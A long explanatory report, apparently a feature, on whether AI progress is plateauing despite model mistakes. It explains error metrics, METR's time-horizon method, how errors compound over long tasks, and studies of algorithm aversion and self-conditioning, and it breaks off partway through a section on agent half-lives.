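# Gradual or sudden automation of knowledge work by AI, and how to tell whether progress is plateauing while models still make mistakes

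## What does it mean to say that AI progress has plateaued?

Large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do a good deal of knowledge work, which is paid work that mainly produces information, such as analysis, code, documents or decisions. They also make mistakes, some of them elementary, and many observers infer from these mistakes that the technology has stopped improving. Others expect the same models to take over whole occupations within a few years.

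One day's work with an AI model can seem to support both the view that progress has plateaued and the view that it hasn't. Suppose an engineer asks a model to speed up a program that tests trading strategies on past prices, by rewriting its slow parts for a graphics chip. The job would take a skilled programmer about eight hours, and the model completes it. She then asks for a simple fact from Wikipedia, which a person could find in a minute, and the model gets it wrong. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) tested models on both kinds of task. METR (2026), the nonprofit behind that paper, estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds half the time at software tasks that take a skilled human about 12 hours, yet the same model failed some tasks that take less than 15 minutes.

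Two questions follow. Has improvement stopped? And will the automation of knowledge work come suddenly or by degrees?

### Level, rate of change, reliability and adoption

People who argue about AI "progress" may mean capability, reliability or adoption. Capability is what a model can do when given the task and the information it needs, whether or not anyone uses it for that. People may mean the level of capability or its rate of change from one model to the next. Reliability is how consistently and predictably a system succeeds on repeated and slightly varied tasks. Adoption is how much firms use the system.

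Reliability is the easiest of these to overlook, because an average score doesn't show it. Two models can both pass two thirds of all attempts, even if one always passes the same two thirds of the tasks and the other passes every task two times out of three. If a model has to succeed three times in a row on the same task, the first passes 67% of tasks and the second about 30%. ShellBench, a test of everyday chores involving emails, calendars, receipts and phishing attempts, checks for this by running each task three times under identical conditions. According to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, the best scorer, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, passed all three runs on fewer than half of the tasks.

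Models can also advance to longer tasks without becoming more reliable, even within one set of results. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model set a record at a 50% success rate, with tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes. At an 80% success rate, it managed tasks of only 27 minutes, about the same as older models. On adoption, *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, published in the newsletter Faster, Please! in May 2026, argued that a new record on such a test would not by itself persuade large companies to give AI control.

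| What stays flat | What rises meanwhile | How it can happen |
|---|---|---|
| Level | Adoption | A firm gives last year's model to all its staff |
| Rate of change | Level | Each new model adds as much as the one before |
| Reliability | Level | A model reaches longer tasks but slips on short ones as often as its predecessor |
| Adoption | Level | Models pass harder tests while firms wait for proof that they can trust them |

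In this report, a plateau is a lasting fall in the rate of capability improvement to near zero. If the rate is constant but well above zero, capability is still improving steadily. A lasting but smaller fall in the rate is a slowdown. A pause is a stretch without visible improvement after which the earlier trend resumes, so nobody can be sure it is a pause until it is over.

Judging whether automation is sudden or gradual requires distinguishing it from assistance. Here, a task counts as automated if a machine does it to a usable standard without human correction, and as assisted if a person still has to edit the result. A single occupation can involve both. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's own coding agents, which are models that can run programs and act on a computer over many steps, succeed without human help. They succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring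 training runs, 35% in launching them, and 25% in writing code for the systems that serve finished models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that an apparently complete assignment can contain mistakes that need substantial human correction. Such an assignment counts as assisted even if it is logged as done.

### Three ways to count errors

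"The model has an error rate of 2%" is an unfinished statement. Two per cent of what?

One example of an office task with ten steps is preparing the monthly expense summary for a firm with five departments. The model opens the folder of receipts, reads the amounts, converts foreign currencies, checks the amounts against the card statement, assigns each expense to a department, sorts the expenses by type, flags missing receipts, totals each department's expenses, enters the totals in a table, and sends it to the finance manager.

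Suppose the model does this a hundred times and gets 20 of the 1,000 steps wrong. Its error rate per step is 2%, so its step accuracy is 98%. Later steps happen to repair five of the errors. Each of the other 15 makes one department's total wrong, each time in a different summary. The hundred summaries contain 500 totals, so the error rate per answer is 3%. But the manager needs all five totals in a summary to be right, and 15 of the hundred summaries contain a wrong one. The error rate per task is therefore 15%, and the task success rate is 85%.

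An enthusiast can quote the 2% figure and a critic the 15% figure, and both are accurate. The gap between them also depends on the length of the task, because errors compound over its steps.

Percentages are awkward for comparing systems that rarely fail. Statisticians often use log-odds instead, which are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure.

| Success rate | Odds of success | Log-odds (natural logarithm) | Failures per 1,000 attempts |
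|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 | 500 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.2 | 100 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.6 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 999 to 1 | 6.9 | 1 |

If a model's success rate rises from 50% to 90%, then to 99% and 99.9%, the gains shrink from 40 percentage points to 9 to 0.9, but they are nearly equal in log-odds, at 2.2 to 2.4 each. Going from 98% to 99% halves the number of failures and adds about 0.7 to the log-odds, while going from 50% to 51% adds only 0.04. Progress above 99% therefore looks almost flat on a percentage chart, even though the same results may still be climbing on a log-odds chart.

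The right scale depends on how serious a failure is. Few users of a film recommender would notice an improvement from 99% to 99.9% accuracy, but for a payroll office that sends out 10,000 payslips, the same improvement would reduce the number of wrong ones from 100 to 10.

### How METR computes a time horizon

Much of the argument about a plateau depends on one chart from Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR). The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes METR as a 30-person organisation in Berkeley, California, that spun out of another AI safety nonprofit in 2023. Private philanthropies provide most of its funding, and the major AI companies give it computing credits but no money.

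METR measures a model by its time horizon, the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. A task's length is the time a skilled human needs to do it. For the original version, Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Finding a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and the longest tasks take around 30 hours. Skilled professionals made more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. For most tasks, METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives a very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no usable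 human time.

Each model then tries every task about eight times, and a program scores each attempt, which counts as either a pass or a fail. When a task has a graded score, METR sets the pass mark at a level that represents human performance, so half-finished work on a hard task usually fails.

The last stage is a curve. METR plots each model's success rate against the logarithm of the human time and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that runs from near 100% for very short tasks down towards zero for very long ones. This is the model's success-duration curve. In log-odds it becomes a straight line:

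$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta\,(\ln h - \ln t)$$

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a human, and *h* and *β* are numbers that METR estimates separately for each model. When *t* equals *h*, the right-hand side is zero and the chance of success is 50%, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The slope *β* determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. An 80% chance of success means odds of four to one, so the 80% horizon is *h* multiplied by (1/4)^(1/*β*).

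Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest model in the original paper, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. Moving from 50% to 80% success quadruples the odds, and for this model it required tasks about a quarter as long, which corresponds to a slope of about 1. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, a nearly elevenfold reduction that gives a slope of about 0.6. Its curve extends to longer tasks and falls more gradually, so it fails more often than Sonnet on tasks far shorter than each model's own 50% horizon.

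Since the fitted curve has only two parameters, failures on short tasks also shift the estimate for long ones. METR refitted the curve for Opus 4.6 after counting every failure on a task under 15 minutes as a success. This hypothetical model is strictly better than the real one, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than 2 hours. The real model's failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve and so raised the 50% horizon. A high 50% horizon can therefore partly reflect such failures, which is a good reason to read it together with the 80% horizon.

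### Common misreadings

The hours in a 12-hour horizon measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, not how long the model runs. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, from an investment newsletter, wrongly presented METR's chart as showing how long an AI system can be expected to keep working before it gets lost or needs help. METR reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour maths problems also don't add up to a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could do them at the same time.

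A 12-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model can reliably do every shorter task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer cannot tell from the horizon which group a two-hour task belongs to. One of the original paper's authors, writing for METR (2026), adds that work where errors are costly and hard to detect is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more.

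The horizon also depends on the kind of task. The same author reports that horizons for visual computer use (operating a screen by sight) are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. The people whose completion times set the scale resemble new hires or freelancers, who know little about the project. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, asked why people still write their own emails when most emails take less than an hour and the best model of the time had a one-hour horizon. Much of its answer was that the model lacks context, such as the sender's calendar, what the two parties said last week, or whether the sender wants the job on offer.

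Measurements of AI progress can also be imprecise. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left few tasks that could establish its upper limit. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), extends the suite. The additions include more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take humans far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

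The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus makes a more basic objection in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, which is that a graph that requires only 50% success does not address reliable performance at all. That is a fair description of the headline number, and the 80% version only partly addresses this objection. A 99% horizon would address it better, but METR cannot yet measure one. In its post on the limits of the method, METR estimates that this would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length, with almost no faulty ones. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would come out as zero.

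## Do occasional mistakes show that progress has stalled?

The argument from mistakes to a plateau goes like this:

1. AI models still make mistakes.
2. If the technology were still improving, the mistakes would have stopped by now.
3. So the technology has stopped improving.

The first statement is true. OpenAI gave all ChatGPT users its GPT-6 model in October 2026, and according to Engadget's *The biggest limitations of ChatGPT*, the chatbot still makes up supporting evidence and forgets instructions in long conversations. The argument's weak point is the second statement, which usually goes unsaid.

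Some claims of a plateau don't depend on mistakes. Newport's *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* started from the disappointing launch of GPT-5 in August 2025. Constantin's *Stanford AI100 report* (2026) describes a Stanford study's argument that scaling, or training larger models with more data and computing power, is reaching its limits. A chatbot's wrong answer isn't evidence for or against either claim.

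### Two versions of the argument from Gary Marcus

In early February 2025, Marcus asked the free version of ChatGPT for a table of income and population in the US states. It left out more than half of them. When he asked it to count the vowels in the names of Canadian provinces, it treated h as a vowel. Marcus's *ChatGPT in Shambles* contrasts ten minutes of such errors with "claims of exponential progress" and calls ChatGPT "pretty much the same mix of brilliance and stupidity" as two years before. This comes close to inferring a stall from mistakes alone, because he tried one free model in one sitting and didn't compare its answers with an older model's answers to the same requests.

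Marcus made a stronger version of this argument at the end of November 2025, three years after ChatGPT's release. In *ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be*, Marcus (2025) looked back over several companies' models and concluded, "Hundreds of models, always the same failure modes." He had published seven predictions in December 2022, before OpenAI released GPT-4. Among other things, he expected GPT-4 to make stupid errors that nobody could fully anticipate, to hallucinate (state falsehoods fluently), and to connect unreliably to other programs. In 2025 he argued that almost all of this still held for every later model, though he granted that the models had improved quantitatively. He claims that certain kinds of error are inherent to the technology and that removing them will take a different technology.

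That argument is much better than the caricature, because it compares models over time and doesn't treat a mistake as proof that nothing has improved. But it leaves out error rates. "Models still hallucinate" is true whether a model invents a source in one answer out of five or one out of five hundred.

Some critics accept that errors have become rarer but dispute the cause. In May 2026, Marcus called Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a real advance, but he credited much of the recent progress to conventional tools such as code interpreters. Mind Matters (2025) attributed the greater accuracy of models' answers largely to thousands of experts correcting the models' errors after the initial training. Even if these explanations are right, models have improved, though the cause matters for how long the improvement can last.

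### Why a mistake says little about the rate of improvement

Occasional mistakes show that a model's failure rate is above zero, but not whether that rate is falling. Suppose a model fails 40% of tasks in one year, its successor 20% the next, and the one after that 10%. The failure rate is halving every year, yet a user who gives the latest model 30 tasks still has a 96% chance of seeing at least one failure. She would have the same chance with a model that had been stuck at 10% for three years. She needs an earlier measurement of the failure rate to tell the two cases apart.

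Some optimists have forecast that mistakes would end by a certain date, and a single mistake after that date refutes such a forecast. In The Star's *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down* (2025), Marcus recalls that LinkedIn's founder, Reid Hoffman, offered in 2023 to bet any sum that hallucinations would be gone in three months. Marcus says he proposed $100,000 and Hoffman declined. Hallucinations after that deadline count heavily against Hoffman's forecast, but anyone expecting gradual improvement would have predicted them.

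Another form of the argument distinguishes how often models make mistakes from how quickly mistakes are becoming less frequent. *Large Language Model Artificial Intelligence* (Ephektikoi, 2026), a pseudonymous essay written with AI assistance, argues that errors will fall towards a floor above zero because a language model predicts likely words and doesn't check its claims against the world. On this view, a falling error rate is not evidence against an eventual plateau.

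Such a floor is hard to detect early, as a hypothetical example shows. One series of models starts with an error rate of 16% and halves it with each generation, to 8%, 4%, 2% and 1%. Another also starts at 16% but has a floor of 2% and halves only the part above the floor, so its rate falls to 9%, 5.5%, 3.75% and 2.9%. After one generation the two series differ by only one percentage point, but after four the second makes almost three times as many errors. Detecting the floor therefore requires measurements over several generations. Even a proof that some errors will always remain wouldn't establish whether the floor is 2% or 0.002%.

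### How far one mistake should change a forecast

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favours one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the observation if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. Multiplying the earlier odds by this ratio gives the updated odds.

Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 20% chance that AI has plateaued and an 80% chance that it is improving rapidly. The 20% is illustrative, but it fits the view of AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. Landymore's *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall* quotes him in January 2026 as seeing a "clear possibility" of a wall while calling a stall "a minority scenario".

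The forecaster uses a model for a week and catches it in a mistake. She would have had a 99% chance of seeing one under a plateau and a 97% chance under rapid progress, since rapidly improving models also err. Her odds become:

$$\frac{0.20}{0.80}\times\frac{0.99}{0.97}\approx 0.255$$

That corresponds to a probability of 20.3%, so the mistake has hardly changed her view. A week without mistakes would have changed it more, lowering her belief in a plateau to about 8%, because such a week has a 1% chance under a plateau and a 3% chance under rapid progress.

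Now suppose she has kept a fixed set of 100 tasks. The best model of a year ago failed 30 of them, and today's best model fails 28. If the underlying failure rate is still 30%, then 28 failures is an unremarkable result. If the rate has halved to 15%, she should have seen about 15. The likelihood ratio is:

$$\frac{0.30^{28}\times 0.70^{72}}{0.15^{28}\times 0.85^{72}}\approx 230$$

The result is about 230 times more likely if the failure rate stayed constant than if it halved. If those were the only two possibilities, her belief in a plateau would rise from 20% to 98%.

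A smaller improvement is also possible. A fall from 30% to 25% explains 28 failures nearly as well as no change does, with a likelihood ratio of only 1.15. The test makes a halving hard to believe, but it can't distinguish a plateau from a slowdown. The calculation also overstates the certainty of the result, because it assumes that the tasks are independent and that last year's 30% is exact. To tell a plateau from a slowdown, she would need a larger set of tasks or other kinds of evidence to combine with this test.

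### Why people can see more mistakes as models improve

Someone who doesn't test each model on the same set of tasks has to go by the mistakes they happen to notice, and the number they notice also depends on how much people use the models. If a firm gives a model 1,000 tasks and it fails 10% of them, the staff see 100 failures. If the firm gives the next model 5,000 tasks and it fails 3%, they see 150. The number of failures has risen by 50%, although the failure rate has fallen by 70%.

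The same exposure effect applies to the public. *Entre las promesas de la IA y la realidad hay gran distancia*, in the Uruguayan newspaper El País, cites a Pew finding that half of US adults now use a chatbot, more than double the share in 2023, and that a quarter use one every day. If the number of users doubles and each asks as much as before, the error rate has to halve to keep the total number of mistakes constant.

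People also give better models harder work. In the following made-up example, a model's failure rate falls by at least half on both easy and hard tasks, but its user now gives it many more hard ones.

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 9 of 180 fail (5%) | 8 of 20 fail (40%) | 17 of 200 fail (8.5%) |
| This year | 2 of 100 fail (2%) | 20 of 100 fail (20%) | 22 of 200 fail (11%) |

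From the user's point of view the model has become worse, because her overall failure rate has risen from 8.5% to 11%.

Something similar can happen within a single task. *Φ-Bench* (2026) tests whether language models can build the specialised software that AI systems run on. Its researchers counted the error messages each model triggered while it worked, and more capable models, including Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, triggered more of them. The researchers attribute this to these models trying more solutions and correcting them as they go, while weaker models give up early or settle for something simple. Ranking the models by fewest error messages would have put them in roughly the wrong order.

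Another problem with public lists of AI blunders is that their compilers look for failures. Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* describes a cycle in which a critic, usually Marcus, finds trivial tasks that a new model fails. A bigger model then handles those tasks, and critics find slightly less trivial ones that it fails. Every such list therefore has a 100% failure rate, whichever model it covers. Rerunning an old list on a new model is more informative.

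### Why a machine's mistakes cost it more trust

Some of the errors on these lists, such as counting h as a vowel, are probably easier to remember because almost no adult would make them. There is firmer evidence on how people react after they have watched a machine make a mistake.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five experiments with about 2,400 participants in total. In the first, 361 people played admissions officers and predicted how well business students would do, using details such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made predictions from the same data. The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group saw how accurate the model was over 15 students, another saw how accurate their own predictions were, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own predictions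 or the model's on ten more students, at a dollar for each prediction that came close enough.

The model forecast more accurately than people in all five experiments. People's average error was 15–29% larger than the model's in forecasts about the business students, and 90–97% larger in two experiments on ranking US states by airline passengers. Yet participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it. This included people who had seen both the model's and people's results, although 610 of those 741 participants (across all five experiments) had seen the model do better.

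This may be because people lost more confidence in the model than in themselves after seeing results, even though the model's errors were smaller. In the first experiment, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no results and 2.49 among those who had watched only the model. Confidence in their own predictions averaged 2.70 among people who had seen no results and 2.47 among those who had watched only themselves, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. People who had seen no results had more confidence in the model than in themselves, so they weren't hostile to algorithms in general.

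The result held up when Dietvorst and colleagues repeated the first airline experiment with 1,036 people instead of 410. It is less secure among participants who had seen the model make the better forecasts, because the drop in the model's popularity in that group was statistically significant only in the larger airline experiment. Follow-up work in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, 2020) found a limit to the effect, reporting that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts.

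These experiments used simple statistical models and measured which forecaster people would bet on, not whether people thought such models were improving from year to year. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) come closer to that question. In seven preregistered studies, they found that consumers avoid algorithms that err, partly because they assume that an algorithm, unlike a person, can't learn from its mistakes. Emphasising its ability to learn reduced the avoidance. For chatbots, the assumption is partly right, because correcting a model in conversation doesn't usually change the underlying model, but developers can train the next version to avoid the error. Someone who only sees one version repeat a mistake could easily conclude that the technology has stopped improving.

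### When mistakes are evidence of a plateau

Mistakes are evidence of a stall if successive generations of models keep making the same kind of error, at about the same rate, on the same tasks. This test depends on how narrowly each kind of error is defined. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) cites a study of 14 models on a test of short Python programming problems, in which AssertionError and NameError made up 86% of the failures. Python raises an AssertionError when a check in the code fails, so here it mostly means that the program ran and gave a wrong answer. A category that broad will persist as long as models get anything wrong. The categories "hallucination" and "stupid error" are too broad in the same way.

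*ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few papers that compare error types across model generations. Its system uses a language model to write new questions, checks the reference answers with tools such as web search, and focuses on areas where the model being tested has already failed. It then groups the failures that seem to share a cause.

| Model | Release | Error rate per question | Groups of similar failures |
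|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | March 2023 | 75% | 16 |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 63% | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 36% | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 29% | 5 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | September 2023 | 81% | 16 |
| Mistral 7B | May 2024 | 78% | 20 |
| Ministral 8B | October 2024 | 74% | 19 |
| Ministral 3 8B | December 2025 | 57% | 16 |

Newer versions of the OpenAI models made fewer errors and fewer kinds of error. Newer versions of the small models from the French company Mistral also made fewer errors, but just as many kinds. Progress also varied by subject. Between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-5.2, the error rate on short programming problems fell from 80% to 25%, while on questions about common misconceptions it fell only from 67% to 41%. Huang and colleagues also separate weaknesses that disappeared from ones that persisted across versions, and they find that the newer models' failures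 are increasingly in narrow specialities. For example, one group of GPT-5.2's failures concerned a detail of a spectroscopy technique.

This is evidence against the view that nothing has changed since 2023, but a forecaster would want to compare models on the same tasks. Here the system aimed its questions at each model's own weak points, so 29% is far from GPT-5.2's error rate in ordinary use. The number of groups also depends on which model writes the questions. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote them, GPT-5.2's failures fell into ten groups. A direct test would use the same tasks and error categories for every model. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) provides a standard list of error types, drawn from the answers of 83 models on 35 datasets, that could serve as the categories.

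Errors can also point to a coming plateau while their total is still falling. Suppose a model fails 30 tasks out of 100, 20 because it misreads file formats and 10 because it loses track of what it has already done. Its successor misreads formats in only 2 tasks but still loses track in 10. Total failures have dropped by 60%, but the entire gain came from errors that developers knew how to fix, and only two of those are left. Unless someone finds a way to reduce the others, the next model will still fail at least 10 tasks.

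*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) found that repeating calculations and taking the majority answer removed some errors but not others. The researchers had models compute MD5, a standard checksum, through a long series of steps in which each depends on the one before. One model kept track of the steps and passed the arithmetic to another. Arithmetic slips were rare, and majority voting could remove them. Voting on the arithmetic did nothing for the more common failures, in which the coordinating model skipped or repeated a step. One of these failures, a jump from step 40 to step 48, recurred. An error that keeps returning at the same step is unlikely to be a random slip, and repeating the work may reproduce it.

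Weaknesses shared by models from rival companies are another warning sign, since they suggest a problem with the method they all use. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) compared Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 on repairing faults in real software. The models' failures were spread differently across the stages of the work, but misleading context caused errors in all three, which the paper calls a fundamental limitation. The evidence covers only one generation of models, too little to show that the limitation is fundamental. The case would be much stronger if their successors had the same weakness at a similar rate.

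A shift in the kinds of error that users report is harder to interpret. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) examined user-reported problems with open-source models, which people can run on their own computers. For Alibaba's original Qwen, 60% of the reports were about crashes and 21% about incorrect behaviour. For the later Qwen2.5, 40% were about incorrect behaviour. This could mean that errors are becoming more stubborn, since incorrect behaviour is usually harder to notice and diagnose than a crash. But incorrect behaviour would also make up a larger share of reports if crashes had only become rarer, and the reports can't be converted into error rates without knowing how many people used each version.

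Even when no known method reduces an error, someone may discover one next year, or it may take decades. In *The AI Illusion*, Pieraccini (2026) recalls that in the 1990s he and many colleagues in speech technology believed natural spoken conversation with machines was a few years away, and that they kept saying so for decades. According to one 2005 tally, Bill Gates had predicted that speech recognition would be mainstream by 2002, 2003, 2007, 2008, 2010 and 2015. In Pieraccini's account, meeting those expectations took nearly thirty more years and a completely different technology.

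## How does a lower error rate change what a model can finish?

When errors are already rare, a small gain in step accuracy can greatly lengthen the tasks a model finishes. The simplest account of this assumes that the model gets every step right with the same probability *p*, that an error at one step doesn't change the chance of an error at another, and that nobody repairs errors, so a single one ruins the task. The chance of completing two steps is then *p* × *p*, and the chance of completing *n* steps is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times:

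$$P(n) = p^{n}$$

At 98% accuracy per step, the chance of completing the ten-step expense summary without an error is 0.98^10, or 82%. The model in that example succeeded slightly more often, 85% of the time, mainly because it fixed a quarter of its errors in later steps.

The formula also gives the number of steps that a model can finish with a chosen probability *s*. Setting *p*^*n* equal to *s* and taking logarithms gives:

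$$n = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

| Step accuracy | Steps finished at 50% success | Steps finished at 80% success | Steps finished at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | fewer than 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.5% | 138 | 45 | 2 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

If a model's accuracy per step rises from 99% to 99.9%, the tasks it can complete with 50% success become ten times longer. When errors are rare, the length of these tasks in steps is about 0.69 divided by the error rate per step, so halving the error rate doubles the length, whether the rate falls from 2% to 1% or from 0.02% to 0.01%. At low accuracy, a much bigger improvement adds much less. Going from 50% to 60% per step increases the length from one step to about 1.4.

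Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, also use the formula in reverse to ask what step accuracy a model would need for its task length to keep doubling. To complete tasks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps half the time, a model needs a step accuracy of 50%, 71%, 84%, 92%, 96%, 98% and 99%. The first doubling requires a gain of 21 percentage points, while the last requires a gain of one. A chart of step accuracy would therefore level off even if task length kept doubling at a steady rate.

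### LeCun's argument uses the same formula

In March 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, prepared a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed" for a debate at New York University. An autoregressive model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each based on the ones before it. LeCun argued that each token has some chance *e* of making the answer wrong, and that later tokens can't correct the error. An answer of *n* tokens is then correct with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*, which falls exponentially as the answer gets longer. If *e* is 1%, a 1,000-token answer is correct about once in 23,000 attempts.

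This is the compounding formula with *p* written as 1 − *e*, and Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are similar to LeCun's. LeCun keeps the error rate fixed as the answer grows, whereas Sinha and colleagues let the error rate fall for a fixed success rate. If *e* is 0.01% instead of 1%, the 1,000-token answer is correct 90% of the time.

The formula implies that a model with any fixed error rate will nearly always fail if the answer is long enough, but also that a model will nearly always succeed at any given length if its error rate is low enough. Whether long answers are bound to fail therefore depends on how far error rates fall and whether a single error ruins the answer, and the formula settles neither. The assumption that one error ruins the answer is especially doubtful for single tokens, because a model can write a wrong number and correct it two lines later.

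### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues also measured how long models can keep carrying out a plan in practice. To test this separately from the ability to make a plan, they supplied the plan and all the necessary knowledge. Each model received a dictionary that matched common five-letter English words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. In every turn, it got one word, looked up the number, and added it to a running total.

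The researchers gave this task to seven openly available models: Alibaba's Qwen3 with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), and Google's Gemma 3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All except the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. Even the best, the largest Qwen3, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns, meaning that more than half of its runs contained a mistake by then. A model with a constant step accuracy of 99% would have taken 69 turns to fall that far. Larger models lasted considerably longer than small ones, even though the task needed no extra knowledge or planning, and the benefit of size did not appear to shrink over the few sizes tested.

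The models became less accurate as the conversation went on, so accuracy on the first turn was a poor guide to accuracy on later turns. Long conversations might be harder to handle whatever they contain, or a model's earlier errors in the conversation might make it more likely to err again. To separate these explanations, the researchers rewrote the conversation history to contain a chosen share of wrong answers and measured the models' accuracy at turn 100.

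Both explanations were partly right. Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even when the history contained no errors, and it fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. The researchers call the second effect self-conditioning. Much of a model's training involves predicting how a text is most likely to continue, and a text full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum. Very large models, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but wrong answers in the history still lowered their accuracy.

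Self-conditioning can't explain why the models failed within 15 turns, because it begins only after a mistake, and the researchers count a run as failed from its first mistake. It matters more in work where someone could still correct an early mistake, because the model becomes less accurate just when it needs to recover.

The effect disappeared when models reasoned before answering. Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason were equally accurate at turn 100 whatever share of their earlier answers was wrong. The researchers noticed that these models didn't refer to their earlier answers in their reasoning. Deleting the history also helped the models that didn't reason, while telling them to check their own work helped only partly.

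Reasoning also let models do far more steps at once. In another test, the researchers gave a model many words in a single turn and measured how many it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could add up no more than six. R1, the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3, could add up over 100.

| Model (2025) | Steps in one turn at 80% success | Error rate per step that the formula implies |
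|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

The last column assumes a constant error rate, so its figures are only rough estimates. They suggest that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differed by less than 0.2 percentage points in step accuracy, although GPT-5 could do 18 times as many steps. The two models would have scored almost the same on a test with one step per question.

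These results come from 2025 models doing an artificial task. Sinha and colleagues say that progress on this task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. In theory, a model could add the numbers in parallel instead of one after another, so the single-turn results may overstate how well it handles steps that depend on each other. The researchers also found self-conditioning in more realistic tests, including shopping on a simulated website.

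Later work has looked at which steps go wrong, and at least some errors can be avoided by changing how the model records its work. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, the checksum experiment in which the coordinating model skipped or repeated steps, involved 196 tool calls that each depended on the one before. By the compounding formula, a model with 99% step accuracy would complete all 196 only 14% of the time, and the paper presents its results as evidence against pessimism based on that formula. The model there had to keep track of the current round without a written counter. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), which tested Qwen3 models of the same sizes as Sinha and colleagues did, reports that a counter stays correct when the model writes it down explicitly.

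More realistic tasks add other kinds of failure. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) analysed more than 3,100 attempts by versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4 at tasks of increasing length in four domains. As the tasks got longer, bad planning and forgetting came to dominate the failures. A language model classified the failures by cause, and its labels agreed well with human ones. The authors conclude that larger models alone won't be enough to complete long tasks reliably. The shift in causes also counts against using a single *p* for every length, since a model that rarely gets a routine step wrong may still forget its plan.

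### Do agents have a half-life?

A running sum has steps that anyone can count, but most knowledge work doesn't. METR's data offer a substitute, which is the time a human needs for the task. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that a model has the same chance of failing during each minute that a human would take. Statisticians call the chance of failing in the next stretch, given no failure so far, the hazard rate. If it is constant, success declines with task length as a radioactive substance decays, and the 50% horizon *h* is the model's half-life:

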